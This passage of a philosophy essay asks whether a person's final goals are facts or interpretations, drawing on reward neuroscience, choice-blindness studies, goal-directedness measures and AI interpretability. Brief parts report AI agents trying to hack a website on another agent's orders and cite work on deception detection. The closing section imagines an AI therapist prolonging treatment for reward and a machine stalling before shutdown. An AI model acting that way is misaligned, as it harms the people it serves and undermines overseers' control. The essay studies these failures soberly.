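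Ned Block described a similar machine in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that remark and prints the next line. It could spend the hour printing replies that defend a love of music. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence it seemed to show belonged to the programmers.

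An interpretationist can reply that nobody could build such a machine. If there were 20 sensible things to say at each of 100 turns, the list would need about 10¹³⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that talks like a person must therefore work without storing every possible conversation. This makes behaviour good evidence of what is happening inside, but it doesn't defend premise 1. That premise is about what having a goal consists in, so a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to it.

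A bolder reply is that the marionette does have goals. Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable and thinks that the Martian setting misleads us. He says that shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting it inside the skull should not change our opinion of the body's mental life. He also points out that if the answer depended on whether thinking beings controlled the marionette, the interpreter could never finish checking, because the Martians might themselves be marionettes of the Venusians, and the Venusians of somebody else.

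Moving the computer doesn't remove the list, though, and the list bothers most people. Byrne offers them a more cautious reply. If being a hollow shell disqualifies a body from having desires, we can tell the interpreter that the body is hollow, because interpretationism doesn't require her to ignore inner facts.

She would still need a reason to think the list disqualifies the marionette. One reason is that its entries are independent of each other, so nothing inside the marionette unites the behaviour that the goal is supposed to explain. If a woman stops loving music, thousands of things she would have done change together, presumably because of some connected change in her brain. To make the marionette stop acting like a music lover, an engineer would have to rewrite thousands of entries one by one.

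This seems to me the most attractive version of interpretationism, but it affects the argument for convention less than it might appear. The marionette shows at most that inner facts help determine whether something has goals at all. The overtime worker has an ordinary brain however we interpret her. To decide whether she loves money, we would need to know which states of an ordinary brain are final goals.

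### Schroeder on reward

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argues that a desire is a connection between the thing wanted and a kind of learning, such as a rat's learning to press a lever for food. He holds that pursuing the thing and feeling pleased on getting it are only the usual effects of desire. On his theory, a person wants something for its own sake when her brain treats it as a reward, which means that representing it tends to contribute to a signal that strengthens the mental connections that were active just before.

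Suppose the overtime worker opens her banking app and sees that her balance has grown. On Schroeder's theory, money is one of her final goals if the sight of a larger balance feeds into the learning signal as a reward, but only a means if it matters just because her brain predicts concerts from it. Unlike Mill, Schroeder doesn't require her to enjoy having money. Nor does he ask, as Dennett would, whether attributing a love of money to her improves our predictions. His theory also handles habits well. A well-trained rat may keep pressing a lever because of connections that past rewards built up, even though its brain doesn't treat lever-pressing as a reward.

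Neuroscientists have found a brain signal that seems to fit this role. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described experiments in which monkeys' dopamine-releasing cells fired when the animal unexpectedly got juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the cells fired at the cue instead. If the juice then didn't arrive, their activity dipped at the moment it was due. Their activity seemed to reflect the difference between what the animal got and what it had expected. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and her colleagues showed that artificially activating such cells could make rats learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

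Other experiments are harder for the theory. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a lever came before a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went to it eagerly, though they had never tasted the salt as something good. Schroeder could fairly say that the drugs changed what the rats' brains were disposed to treat as a reward, but the case still shows that motivation can change without a new reward to learn from. Mice bred to make no dopamine still prefer sweetened water to plain, so either dopamine is not the whole of the reward system or wanting does not require it.

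We can also easily imagine the usual signs of desire without any reward learning. Suppose an injury leaves the overtime worker unable to learn anything from reward, but she still saves for concerts, chooses them over other ways to spend an evening and is miserable when they are cancelled. I doubt many people would say she had stopped wanting to hear music.

### Where the reward enters

Schroeder's theory faces a more particular difficulty over means and ends, because dopamine cells respond to both. On the standard account, the learning signal is

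reward now + discount × value of the next situation − value expected.

A pay packet can raise this signal by being rewarding or by leading to a situation with high value. We can calculate the signal on two readings of the overtime worker that place the reward differently. On Reading A, the concert has a reward of 1 and earning money has none. On Reading C, earning money has a reward of 0.9, the concert has none, and keeping the money has a reward of −1.

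Suppose she expects an evening at home, worth 0.5, and her employer unexpectedly gives her a paid shift. On Reading A the signal is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. On Reading C it is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the hall then cancels the concert while she still has the money, the signal is 0 − 1 = −1 on Reading A and −1 − 0 = −1 on Reading C. The signals always match because shifting the rewards also shifts her predictions by an amount that offsets the change.

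So even a perfect recording of the signal would not show whether money was the reward. A neuroscientist would have to trace the signal's inputs to find out whether news of money arrives by the same route as, say, the taste of sugar, or through the part of the brain that makes predictions. If the route is the same as for sugar, a realist would conclude that money is a final goal. An interpretationist might well agree, but because the route is evidence of how she would behave in unusual circumstances. For example, if she became much more impatient, the fixed rewards in Reading C would keep her working, whereas under Reading A she would rest.

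They would still disagree if the route made no difference to anything she would ever do, learn or feel. The realist would insist there was a further truth about what she wanted, but it is hard to see what anyone would lose by denying it.

### Wires without labels

Is it an interpretation to call a brain state "the final goal"? In a post called *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of its policy. *White-box* knowledge adds its internal parts and their connections. *Structured white-box* knowledge also includes what the parts mean, so that we can label one "beliefs", another "preferences" and a third "action selector".

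Suppose we have white-box knowledge of the overtime worker and find three parts. One predicts the results of her actions, one gives each result a number, and one picks the action whose result has the highest number. The natural label for the second part is "preferences", but we could also label it "aversions" and say that the third part picks whatever she is most averse to, which describes her reversed twin. The wiring is the same under both sets of labels, so studying it more closely won't show which set is right.

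Byrne makes a related point about beliefs. Suppose that when a man glimpses a rabbit, a light bulb marked "rabbit" comes on in his brain. An interpreter who saw the bulb could not tell from its label alone that the man believed there was a rabbit ahead, because someone would still have to establish what the bulb does.

Schroeder's theory rules out the twin because it defines a reward as something that strengthens what led to it, and music strengthens ticket-buying. But defining reward by its effects is fairly close to the interpretationist's requirement that people mostly act on their goals. Both views assume a connection between wanting something and getting it. I think they are right to assume this, since a state with no such connection would hardly count as a desire.

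But an assumption of this kind applies to everyone, so it doesn't let us choose a reading for each person. Chemists had to decide to use "water" for H₂O and not for every clear liquid, but that decision didn't let them choose what was in a given bottle. Similarly, if we decided to use "final goal" for whatever the brain treats as a reward, that would apply equally to the hoarder, the monk and the overtime worker. Each interpreter's purposes would then have little influence on the choice of reading, contrary to premise 4.

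There may also be no single part of the brain to label as a person's preferences. Preferences could be something an observer calculates from many parts at once, as an economist calculates inflation from thousands of prices. An economist can get the inflation rate wrong even though it isn't found in any one shop, and an observer could be wrong about a person's preferences in the same way.

### Reading a machine

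Nobody can yet trace the brain wiring behind a person's love of money. Artificial systems are easier to examine, because engineers can record and change every number inside them. Chalmers uses the term *propositional interpretability* for the attempt to find a system's beliefs, goals and similar attitudes in this way. His ideal is a "thought log", a running list of those attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

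Chalmers took the project from Lewis, who imagined knowing all the physical facts about Karl and working out from them what he believes, desires and means. Lewis suggested recording each attitude with its strength, its time and a sentence expressing its content. He said that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task, but interpreting an AI system nearly is, since we can start from its program, current state and surroundings instead of all the physical facts.

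We would still need a theory of which computational facts amount to which attitudes. Chalmers says that most theories rely on what a state carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. The classic principle for goals concerns use and is much like Stalnaker's definition of desire in terms of action and belief. Chalmers expects AI systems to obey some version of this principle because it is plausibly part of what believing and wanting are. So although he looks inside the machine, he uses a standard that an interpretationist would recognise.

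The existing tools work better for beliefs than for goals. Researchers often train a *probe*, a small program that predicts some fact from a system's internal activity. They can train one to read off the position of the pieces in a board game because they know the true position, but they don't have the correct answers for goals. Other tools pick out millions of separate features in a language model, a program trained to predict text. One feature is active when the model flatters the user. But as Chalmers notes, a system can flatter without having the concept of flattery, let alone the goal of flattering anyone.

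Two experiments from 2026 came closer to settling the matter. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write programs that carried out several small tasks in order, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 components whose combined output seemed to represent the next task. When they took this output from shortly before the model began writing the code for a task, fed it into a separate run and asked what was happening, the model described the right task more than 90 per cent of the time. When they transplanted the output into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same task using different code.

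The model did not keep its goal in mind as people are supposed to. It seemed to keep rereading its instructions, comparing them with the code so far and working out what was left. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore say that whether it had a goal depends on one's theory. It did not if a goal must be a single state that lasts until the job is done. It did on Fodor's view, which requires only an explicit representation whenever the goal causes behaviour. Here researchers had looked inside and largely agreed about what they found, and they still had to decide what to call it. (All the goals in question were steps that a user had asked for, so the experiment says little about final goals.)

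*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the other experiment, in which a language model had to navigate a maze to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key.

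This is the link-breaking test from the case of the overtime worker, and its result is just as hard to interpret. The model may have acquired a slight final goal of having keys, or something more like a rat's habit. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress.

They also used probes to reconstruct the model's own map of simpler mazes, which was rather blurred. On average, about 58 per cent of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate. This suggests that many of the errors came from false beliefs and not from some other goal, which behaviour alone can't show. Some of the moves may have fitted the map by luck, since there were only four possible moves, and altering the model's internal activity didn't reliably change what it did. The researchers took the beliefs from inside the model, but they supplied the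 goal themselves when they counted a move towards the goal square as right.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers want a general measure partly because an AI system may pursue goals that no person gave it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) mentions a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents tried to hack the website Hugging Face, a goal that another AI agent had given them.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. They choose a possible goal and work out how an agent would behave if it pursued that goal with various degrees of skill, making no further assumptions about it. They then score the agent by how much better the best of these predictions does than random guessing. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. It scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the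 time, and 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, if it always does.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. The measure shows that the mouse's behaviour is not accidental, but not whether it runs toward the cheese or away from it, so the overtime worker and her reversed twin get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for an agent that does worse than chance. That would favour the ordinary reading by assuming that agents pursue what they want.

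A means can also be hard to tell from an end. Suppose the worker accepts every extra shift, and the shifts help her go to concerts only by earning her money. Her choice of shifts then scores 0.69 both for wanting concerts and for wanting money. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions can affect an end only through a certain means, the agent scores at least as high for the means as for the end. They call such means "pseudo-terminal goals". The two goals may still be different, but we have to break the link between them to tell them apart.

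Scores also depend on which goals we consider. Any agent that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, much like the worker on the greedy reading. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a score as evidence about an agent, relative to the features someone chose to measure. They add that looking inside the agent might eventually work better.

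Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for goal-directedness in a language model's internal activity. They reasoned that an agent which is rarely rewarded has to plan further ahead, so they used rare feedback in training as a stand-in for goal-directedness. They trained some copies of the model on feedback about every word-like unit of text, and others on feedback about a single random one. A program could then mostly identify from a copy's internal activity which kind of feedback it had received, even when the copies had trained on a different set of maths problems. But the program detected a difference in training, which Xu and Rivera assumed amounts to a difference in goal-directedness, and it can't be used to identify what any of the goals are.

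### Is it in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither approach can be objective, mainly because we don't know how finely to specify a goal. Perhaps the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, only the protein in it, or just to stop being hungry. We could also ask whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. Any description we choose could be made more detailed.

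Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside a system brings its own problems. Different systems may realise the same goal in different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Goals may also depend on the surroundings. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese, though nothing in its head represents cheese as such. To show how hard probing is, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether another program could tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance.

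They conclude that a measurement shows only how well a system fits the framework someone used to describe it. They think such measurements have some value, but they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents.

We can often solve the problem of detail by the same means as before. If we replace the cheddar with mozzarella and the mouse runs to it just as fast, the mouse doesn't want cheddar in particular. MacDermott and colleagues describe an agent that would be content with any of four squares. It heads for the nearest one, so it looks strongly directed at that square alone. If we blocked that square, the agent would go to another, but an agent that wanted only that square would not.

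Some questions would remain. Perhaps nothing the mouse would ever do could settle whether it wants cheese, or cheese but not the legal title to it. If so, its goal is probably vague, just as it is vague how many grains make a heap. This indeterminacy doesn't entitle the observer to pick an answer.

The failed probe is weak evidence that there are no goals to find. A researcher could presumably discover which task a network had learned by giving it some examples and checking its answers, so the information was in the settings even though one kind of program failed to extract it. Sen Sharma and colleagues have since had much more success by recording a network's activity while it runs, though mostly with goals they already knew.

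*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the general charge by saying that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to a list of candidate goals. This seems right but incomplete. The length of a coastline depends on the ruler's length, but once we choose a ruler, there is a correct answer. Similarly, there is a correct score for how well a love of money predicts the worker's shifts. The reply leaves open which goals belong on the list and which of two equally high scorers is final.

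In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) embrace this openness. They treat goals and beliefs as a perspective that an observer may take on a system, and ask which attributions are permissible. An attribution consists of an imaginary environment, which represents the system's beliefs, and a signal that marks success. It is permissible if the system's policy maximizes the system's chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

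For every policy without randomness, there is provably some attribution of beliefs and goals that makes it the only best policy. We can always say that the system believes it can succeed only by doing exactly what it does. Having goals in this thin sense therefore doesn't distinguish people from thermostats.

Their framework also shows how an observer can replace a belief with a goal when explaining behaviour over time. Suppose a woman posts a job application, thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it arrived, and spends the next day preparing another copy. We could say that she now believes the first one went astray. We could explain the same behaviour by saying that she still thinks it probably arrived, but acts as though it did not because only then would a second copy matter. We might be able to find out which belief she had by using a probe like the one Arghal and colleagues used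 on the maze, if we could make one for people.

McGregor and colleagues assume that attributing goals is optional, and their theorem doesn't prove it. Some curve will fit any set of observations of a planet, but astronomers don't get to choose the planet's orbit. They need a way to rank the curves. McGregor and colleagues admit that they can't yet rank attributions, and they doubt that it would ever be useful to explain a real agent by saying that it thinks it must do precisely what it does. They suspect that a ranking will come from considering an agent's limited memory and reasoning, which would be another reason to look inside the agent.

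*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this matters more for machines than for animals. We can more or less assume that a dog wants food, and work out from its behaviour where it thinks the food is. With a language model, we are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. Several combinations of goals and beliefs may predict the same behaviour in every situation we care about, and there may be no fact about which is correct. We know much more about the overtime worker from the start, since she has a human brain and we know roughly what people tend to want.

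## People as interpreters of their own goals

The overtime worker says that she takes extra shifts because tickets are expensive. So far, this report has treated her remark as one more piece of behaviour for an interpreter to explain. But she also interprets herself, and she knows her own history far better than the hoarder or the monk does. According to premise 4 of the argument for convention, the interpreter's purposes are the only basis for choosing between readings that tie. If her own reading takes precedence over everyone else's, outsiders cannot make that choice.

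She might have this authority because she knows what she wants, as an eyewitness knows what happened, or because saying that she works for the music helps make it true.

### Explaining one's own choices

"Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was best. Forty per cent picked the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with the same everyday theories they would use to explain a stranger's.

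The stocking experiment shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which of them gave a wrong reason. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, also complained that nobody was continuing this work, although the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness. They had devised a card trick to catch individuals explaining choices they had not made.

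Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately spotted 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent. Counting everything they said afterwards raised the figure to 26 per cent at most. They did no better when the two faces looked quite different. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps *choice blindness*.

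Independent raters found the reasons people gave for swapped faces as confident and detailed as those for faces they had really chosen. Some participants must have invented their reasons, because they praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a woman's smile, while holding a photograph of someone solemn. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, tried similar swaps with jam and tea. People detected no more than a third of them, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

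Many people may notice the swap and not mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this in two experiments, with 64 participants in all, by measuring pupil size, because pupils widen with surprise. Participants' pupils widened after a swap whether or not they reported it. The researchers also asked participants afterwards to pick out the swapped trials, and concluded that people had often noticed swaps and kept quiet. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found that participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

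These results cast doubt on the original detection rates, but they don't show that politeness explains the whole effect. A participant's pupils may widen without her knowing why, or she may trust the experimenter and honestly decide that she misremembered. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* reports an online experiment in which people still claimed some choices they had not made, even after being told to look out for false ones. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the first experiment had ruled out mere fear of speaking up.

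### When the wrong answer sticks

Psychologists have believed for more than sixty years that choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, which Lee and Holyoak (2024) describe, people rate some options, choose between pairs of them and then rate them again. The gap between their ratings of the chosen and rejected options tends to grow. But Keith Chen and Jane Risen found the same growth when people chose only after both ratings, so the choice could not have caused it. They suggested that people have stable preferences which any single rating measures imperfectly. If someone rates Athens and Paris equally and then chooses Athens, she probably liked Athens a little more all along, and her next rating is likely to show it.

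The card trick avoids this problem because it makes people believe they chose the option they had turned down. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose between pairs of faces, swapped some of the photographs and later showed everyone the same pairs again. People picked the same face 93 per cent of the time without a swap, 57 per cent after a swap, and 44 per cent after a swap they had not detected. If their preferences had been stable and only the measurements noisy, they should have returned to their first choice. At the end, participants rated the faces one at a time, and gave those they had originally rejected an average of 5.2 out of 10 after a swap, against 4.6 without one.

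In later experiments on political attitudes, people's attitudes changed much more when they had also argued for the position they wrongly thought they had taken. So inventing a reason for a preference may help to create that preference.

A preference between two strangers' faces is slight, and we wouldn't expect a card trick to change a lifelong love of music. People also know some of their attitudes fairly well. *Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited* (2024), which combines the results of earlier studies, concludes that people are largely aware even of the attitudes that psychologists measure indirectly. But the tied readings of the overtime worker differ only over a slight love of money, and slight wants are probably the ones people report least reliably. Her own account of what she wants is useful evidence, but it shouldn't settle the matter by itself.

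### Whether there was a motive to be wrong about

Nick Chater, a British psychologist and co-author of the 2013 experiment, draws a more radical conclusion in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He thinks people have no hidden store of motives to consult. When someone asks us why we did something, we improvise an answer, guided by what we have said and done before. He discusses Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. Because Anna is fictional, there is no truth about her motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks a real Anna who survived and tried to explain herself would only have added more interpretations.

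One reply is that people can be wrong about a goal only if they have a goal to be wrong about. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, points out that people often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it. That remark makes sense only if wanting a thing differs from thinking one wants it. Similarly, we can say that a participant invented her reason for choosing a face only because we know she chose the other one.

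This reply works better for some mistakes than for others. The shoppers were wrong about what had influenced them, but nobody thinks they had a hidden preference for the right-hand pair of stockings. The participants who received the wrong photograph did have a preference that they could be wrong about, and nearly all of them expressed it again when nobody interfered. Chater could say that they were following their own precedent, but an interpretationist will count a precedent followed that reliably as a preference.

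Chater's argument therefore threatens Fodor's view more than Dennett's. Even if the overtime worker has no inner record that she takes the shifts only for the music, there may still be a fact about whether she would take them if the hall closed. Her explanations could be wrong about that fact even if she improvises all of them.

### Deciding what the overtime was for

Improvised explanations can also shape what people do next. Tooming (2014), in *The Communicative Significance of Beliefs and Desires*, notes that philosophers usually assume that we attribute beliefs and desires in order to explain and predict behaviour. Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki think that we also do it to shape one another. On McGeer's account, people learn to behave in ways that others can understand in terms of beliefs and desires, and correct each other when they don't. If a man tells his friends that he wants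 to give up drinking, he gives himself a reason to refuse a beer, and his friends will expect him to refuse it and may object if he doesn't.

A self-description of this kind is partly a commitment. A weather forecaster who predicts rain should revise her forecast if the day is dry, but if the man orders a beer, he can leave it on the bar rather than conclude that he was wrong about himself.

Suppose in December nothing settles whether the overtime worker has a slight love of money. When there are no concerts and the neighbours are drilling, she sometimes goes to work and sometimes stays at home, and no pattern in her choices supports either interpretation. In January a friend asks what all the overtime is for. She thinks about it and decides it's for the music.

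She then starts to act accordingly. She pays her overtime wages into an account for tickets and gives up a well-paid Sunday shift to hear a quartet. When the hall closes for the summer and the drilling starts again, she stays at home because she has nothing to save for that week. By the following December, the interpretation that she works only for the music predicts her behaviour better than its rival. If she had told her friend in January that she liked having savings, and had lived up to that instead, the rival interpretation would have predicted her behaviour better.

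Her choice broke the tie, but not in the way premise 4 describes. If the hoarder says in January that she loves money, he changes nothing about her. But when she says that she works for the music, she begins to change what she would do, and soon everyone has the same evidence for it. She chose her goal much as people choose a career, and once she has it, an outsider who denies it is mistaken. Her authority is limited, though, because if she had announced her love of music and then skipped every concert to work, she would have been wrong.

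Outsiders can still influence her. If the friend had said "You obviously love having money", she might have believed it and begun to save. The experimenters did something similar with the photographs. But giving someone a new preference is different from choosing how to describe the preferences she already has.

Her decision also can't change her past motives. When she says in January that the overtime *was* for the music, she makes those motives sound clearer than they were, because in December she would sometimes have worked for money she had no plans to spend.

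Discovering a final goal differs from deciding on one or drifting into one. If the worker would have stayed at home during the drilling in December just as reliably as she does the next summer, then in January she *discovered* that she worked only for the music, and only her opinion of herself changed. She *decided* on the goal if her behaviour changed because of what she told herself, and would have changed differently if she had told herself something else. The clerk who went on saving after the sea destroyed his cottage may have *drifted* into loving money. In that case his behaviour changed over the years without a decision, and he might discover the change only when he noticed how much he enjoyed his bank statements.

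In real cases, people who interpret their own goals often partly discover them and partly shape them. A woman may notice that she has been humming at work, conclude that music matters to her more than she thought, and buy a piano, which makes her conclusion more true.

### Making sense of one's own past

*Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, 2022) suggests that people acquire many of their values by interpreting their own past behaviour. On this account, they ask, usually without putting it into words, what a coherent person who had done the same things would have been trying to achieve. They then adopt the answer as their own goal and pursue it more consistently than before. The process can repeat, because each new goal produces more behaviour to interpret.

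This could explain how money becomes an end. The clerk had spent twenty years behaving much like someone who loves money. Once his cottage was gone, love of money was an easy explanation for those years. Benson-Tilsen also mentions the finding that people are more willing to put a large, ugly sign in their front garden if they have already agreed to display a small one with a similar message. They may reason that they must care about the cause, since they have already done something for it.

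The psychologist Daryl Bem's earlier self-perception theory similarly holds that people infer their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. Benson-Tilsen adds that they then turn the inferred goal into a real one. But he acknowledges that his hypothesis rules out little. Sometimes a good deed makes people feel entitled to behave worse afterwards, which is the opposite of what happened with the signs. Some people may also keep up an appearance of caring to impress others. We could test this by seeing whether they continue when nobody is watching.

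Another difficulty is that past behaviour fits many goals. Babies pay special attention to snakes, and Benson-Tilsen wonders whether people later interpret this interest as a sign that snakes are dangerous, then asks why they wouldn't conclude that snakes are good to eat. The clerk could likewise decide that he had always loved security, or the sea. As a colleague told Benson-Tilsen, interpretation needs a criterion, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't supply one. A person looking back on her life therefore faces the same problem as any other interpreter, but her answer may change how she lives.

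### Values as a pattern in rewards

Wentworth and Lorell propose a criterion that uses the brain's reward signals instead of behaviour. Their earlier essay describes these signals as evidence people use to learn about their own values. For example, someone tries a Mexican dish called escamoles and enjoys it, so he concludes that it's good. Then he learns that he is eating ant larvae, feels disgusted and thinks less of it. On reflection, he attributes the disgust to an inborn aversion to insects and partly returns to his first opinion.

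*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) explains what a person is learning about when they learn about their own values. No boy called Harry Potter exists, but the books and films about him are much easier to describe if we treat them as showing one boy. On this account, a person's values are likewise real to the extent that their reward signals can be compactly described as coming from one consistent valuation. This is Dennett's test for a real pattern, applied to signals in the brain. The account leaves open that people might fail the test, in which case a sceptic about values would be right.

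The proposal allows people to be wrong about their own values. A man may think he values power and then feel sick at the thought of trampling on a colleague to get it. If he would have felt the same at any earlier time, he has learned something about his values rather than changed them. A person's values do change if her rewards change lastingly with age or pregnancy.

Philosophers disagree about what such signals are evidence of. De Font Reaulx also treats them as evidence of a hidden quantity he calls basic value. Peter Carruthers argues that pleasant feelings represent what is adaptive. On that view, the worker's enjoyment of a concert would be a judgement, perhaps mistaken, about what is good for her as an organism.

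The rats that suddenly craved salt and at once approached a lever they had always avoided are a good test of the proposal. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, also found that the lever partly lost its attraction once the rats' salt levels were normal again, although the rats had not tasted the very salty water since the day of the craving.

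We could say that the rats' values changed twice. One reader of the essay, citing the researcher Steven Byrnes's discussion of these rats, preferred to say that they had always valued a healthy balance in their bodies. The reply was that the more compact description is correct. As the changes accumulate, a single rule, that salt is good when the body lacks it and bad otherwise, becomes shorter than a list of them. *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* reports experiments that also support such a rule. Rats that lacked salt preferred a compartment where they had once drunk salt water, while other rats preferred the one where they had drunk plain water. When the experimenters reversed which rats lacked salt, the preferences reversed too.

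But a rule that mentions the body's needs doesn't show that a rat wants to meet those needs for their own sake. In another of Berridge's experiments, rats that lacked salt still preferred moderately salty water to very salty water, though the saltier water would have restored their salt balance faster.

Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, attributes the sudden craving to inborn circuits whose response to an expected taste depends on the state of the body. He contrasts it with an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When thirsty instead of hungry, the rats pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain only if they had drunk sugar water while thirsty before. Wentworth and Lorell could say that the inexperienced rats already valued sugar water when thirsty but hadn't yet found out.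 That description seems fair, and it also fits a person who doesn't know how much she would enjoy live music until she hears some.

Drugs are a harder case. Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a television whose left half suddenly turns blue. They argue that just as a sensible viewer would blame the set rather than the programme, a sensible person would conclude that the drug is interfering with her reward signals. Byrnes objects that some people just say they love the drug. The rush can be described just as compactly as something they value or as a fault in the signal, so compactness alone doesn't decide between these descriptions.

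Byrnes thinks the difference lies in how people feel about the idea of themselves pursuing the drug. Someone who likes that idea will say she wants the drug and plan to take it again, while someone who dislikes it, perhaps because her friends would disapprove, will describe the craving as an intrusion. People can also switch between these attitudes. A man made drowsy by an allergy pill may at first blame the pill, then grow so drowsy that he stops blaming it, says he doesn't care about his work and goes to bed.

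Wentworth and Lorell reply that people's beliefs about their values already cover this, because taking a drug and being the sort of person who takes it can bring different rewards. That explains how someone could come to disown a craving, but it doesn't show that she is right to disown it. However, if she treats the craving as an intrusion, she may throw the drug away and ask her friends for help, and her conduct will then support her interpretation of herself.

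Another reader asked what would happen if someone lost all her reward signals and received a device for programming new ones. She would probably try to restore her old enjoyments, which suggests that her values had survived without the signals. Wentworth and Lorell compared this to restoring a lost database from a temporary copy. The copy is useful in an emergency, but the database is normally the authoritative record, and the copy may contain errors. For example, the overtime worker has told everyone since January that she finds concerts delightful and money dull, so she would presumably program her rewards that way.

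## What a value learner should do

The overtime worker's friends don't have to decide whether she wants money for its own sake. An assistant that plans her evenings has less freedom, because it must eventually choose between finding her more shifts and finding her cheaper tickets. A mistake about her final goals may do no harm for a long time, since she needs money to hear music under either interpretation. It does harm when the assistant finds a way to get her much more money but less music, or much more music but less money.

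### Stuck at the means

Marklund and colleagues built a small example to show how bad this can get. A person spends most of her time in a common state with a reward of 0. To reach her final goal, which has a large reward, she must pass through an instrumental goal with a reward of −1.

The overtime worker can illustrate this if we change her rewards. Each week there is a 1 in 15 chance that a favourite band announces a concert. She then works extra shifts for a week, which she dislikes (a reward of −1), and goes to the concert the week after (20). The full cycle, including the wait for an announcement, takes 17 weeks on average and brings a total reward of 19, or about 1.12 a week. The worst she could do is take extra shifts every week and never go to a concert, which brings −1 a week.

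Suppose the assistant records all her rewards correctly except the week of shifts, which it puts at 1.5 instead of −1. By its figures, a full round brings 21.5 in 17 weeks, or about 1.26 a week, while endless shifts bring 1.5 a week. So it keeps her at work permanently, which is the worst life available to her. Any figure above 1.25 would have the same effect, though 1.25 is small compared with the 20 it correctly gives the concert.

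Marklund and colleagues call this error *conflation*. The recorded reward blends the true reward with the value, which also counts the rewards likely to follow. In the worker's case, a blend with about 13 per cent value is enough to keep her at work. They proved that, however small the share of value, a machine that maximises the blended reward still produces the worst possible result if the final goal is rewarding enough and rare enough.

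The problem arises in the example because what she wants most is seldom available, while the unpleasant means to it is available every week. If a favourite band played whenever she wanted, a round would take only three weeks, and even the mistaken assistant would send her to the concerts. The safe kind of reward shaping also avoids the problem, because it gives no extra reward for staying at work.

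Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. Getting the key completes the level, and then there is nothing more to earn. A program trained on rewards learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist washing his hands for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the AI therapist values the first minute for its own sake, it may keep asking for single minutes, because a cured patient leaves and gives it no more reward. A machine that gets credit for each step towards switching itself off might likewise keep taking such steps without ever finishing. Both cases are hypothetical, and Marklund and colleagues admit that rewards learned in practice are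 unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

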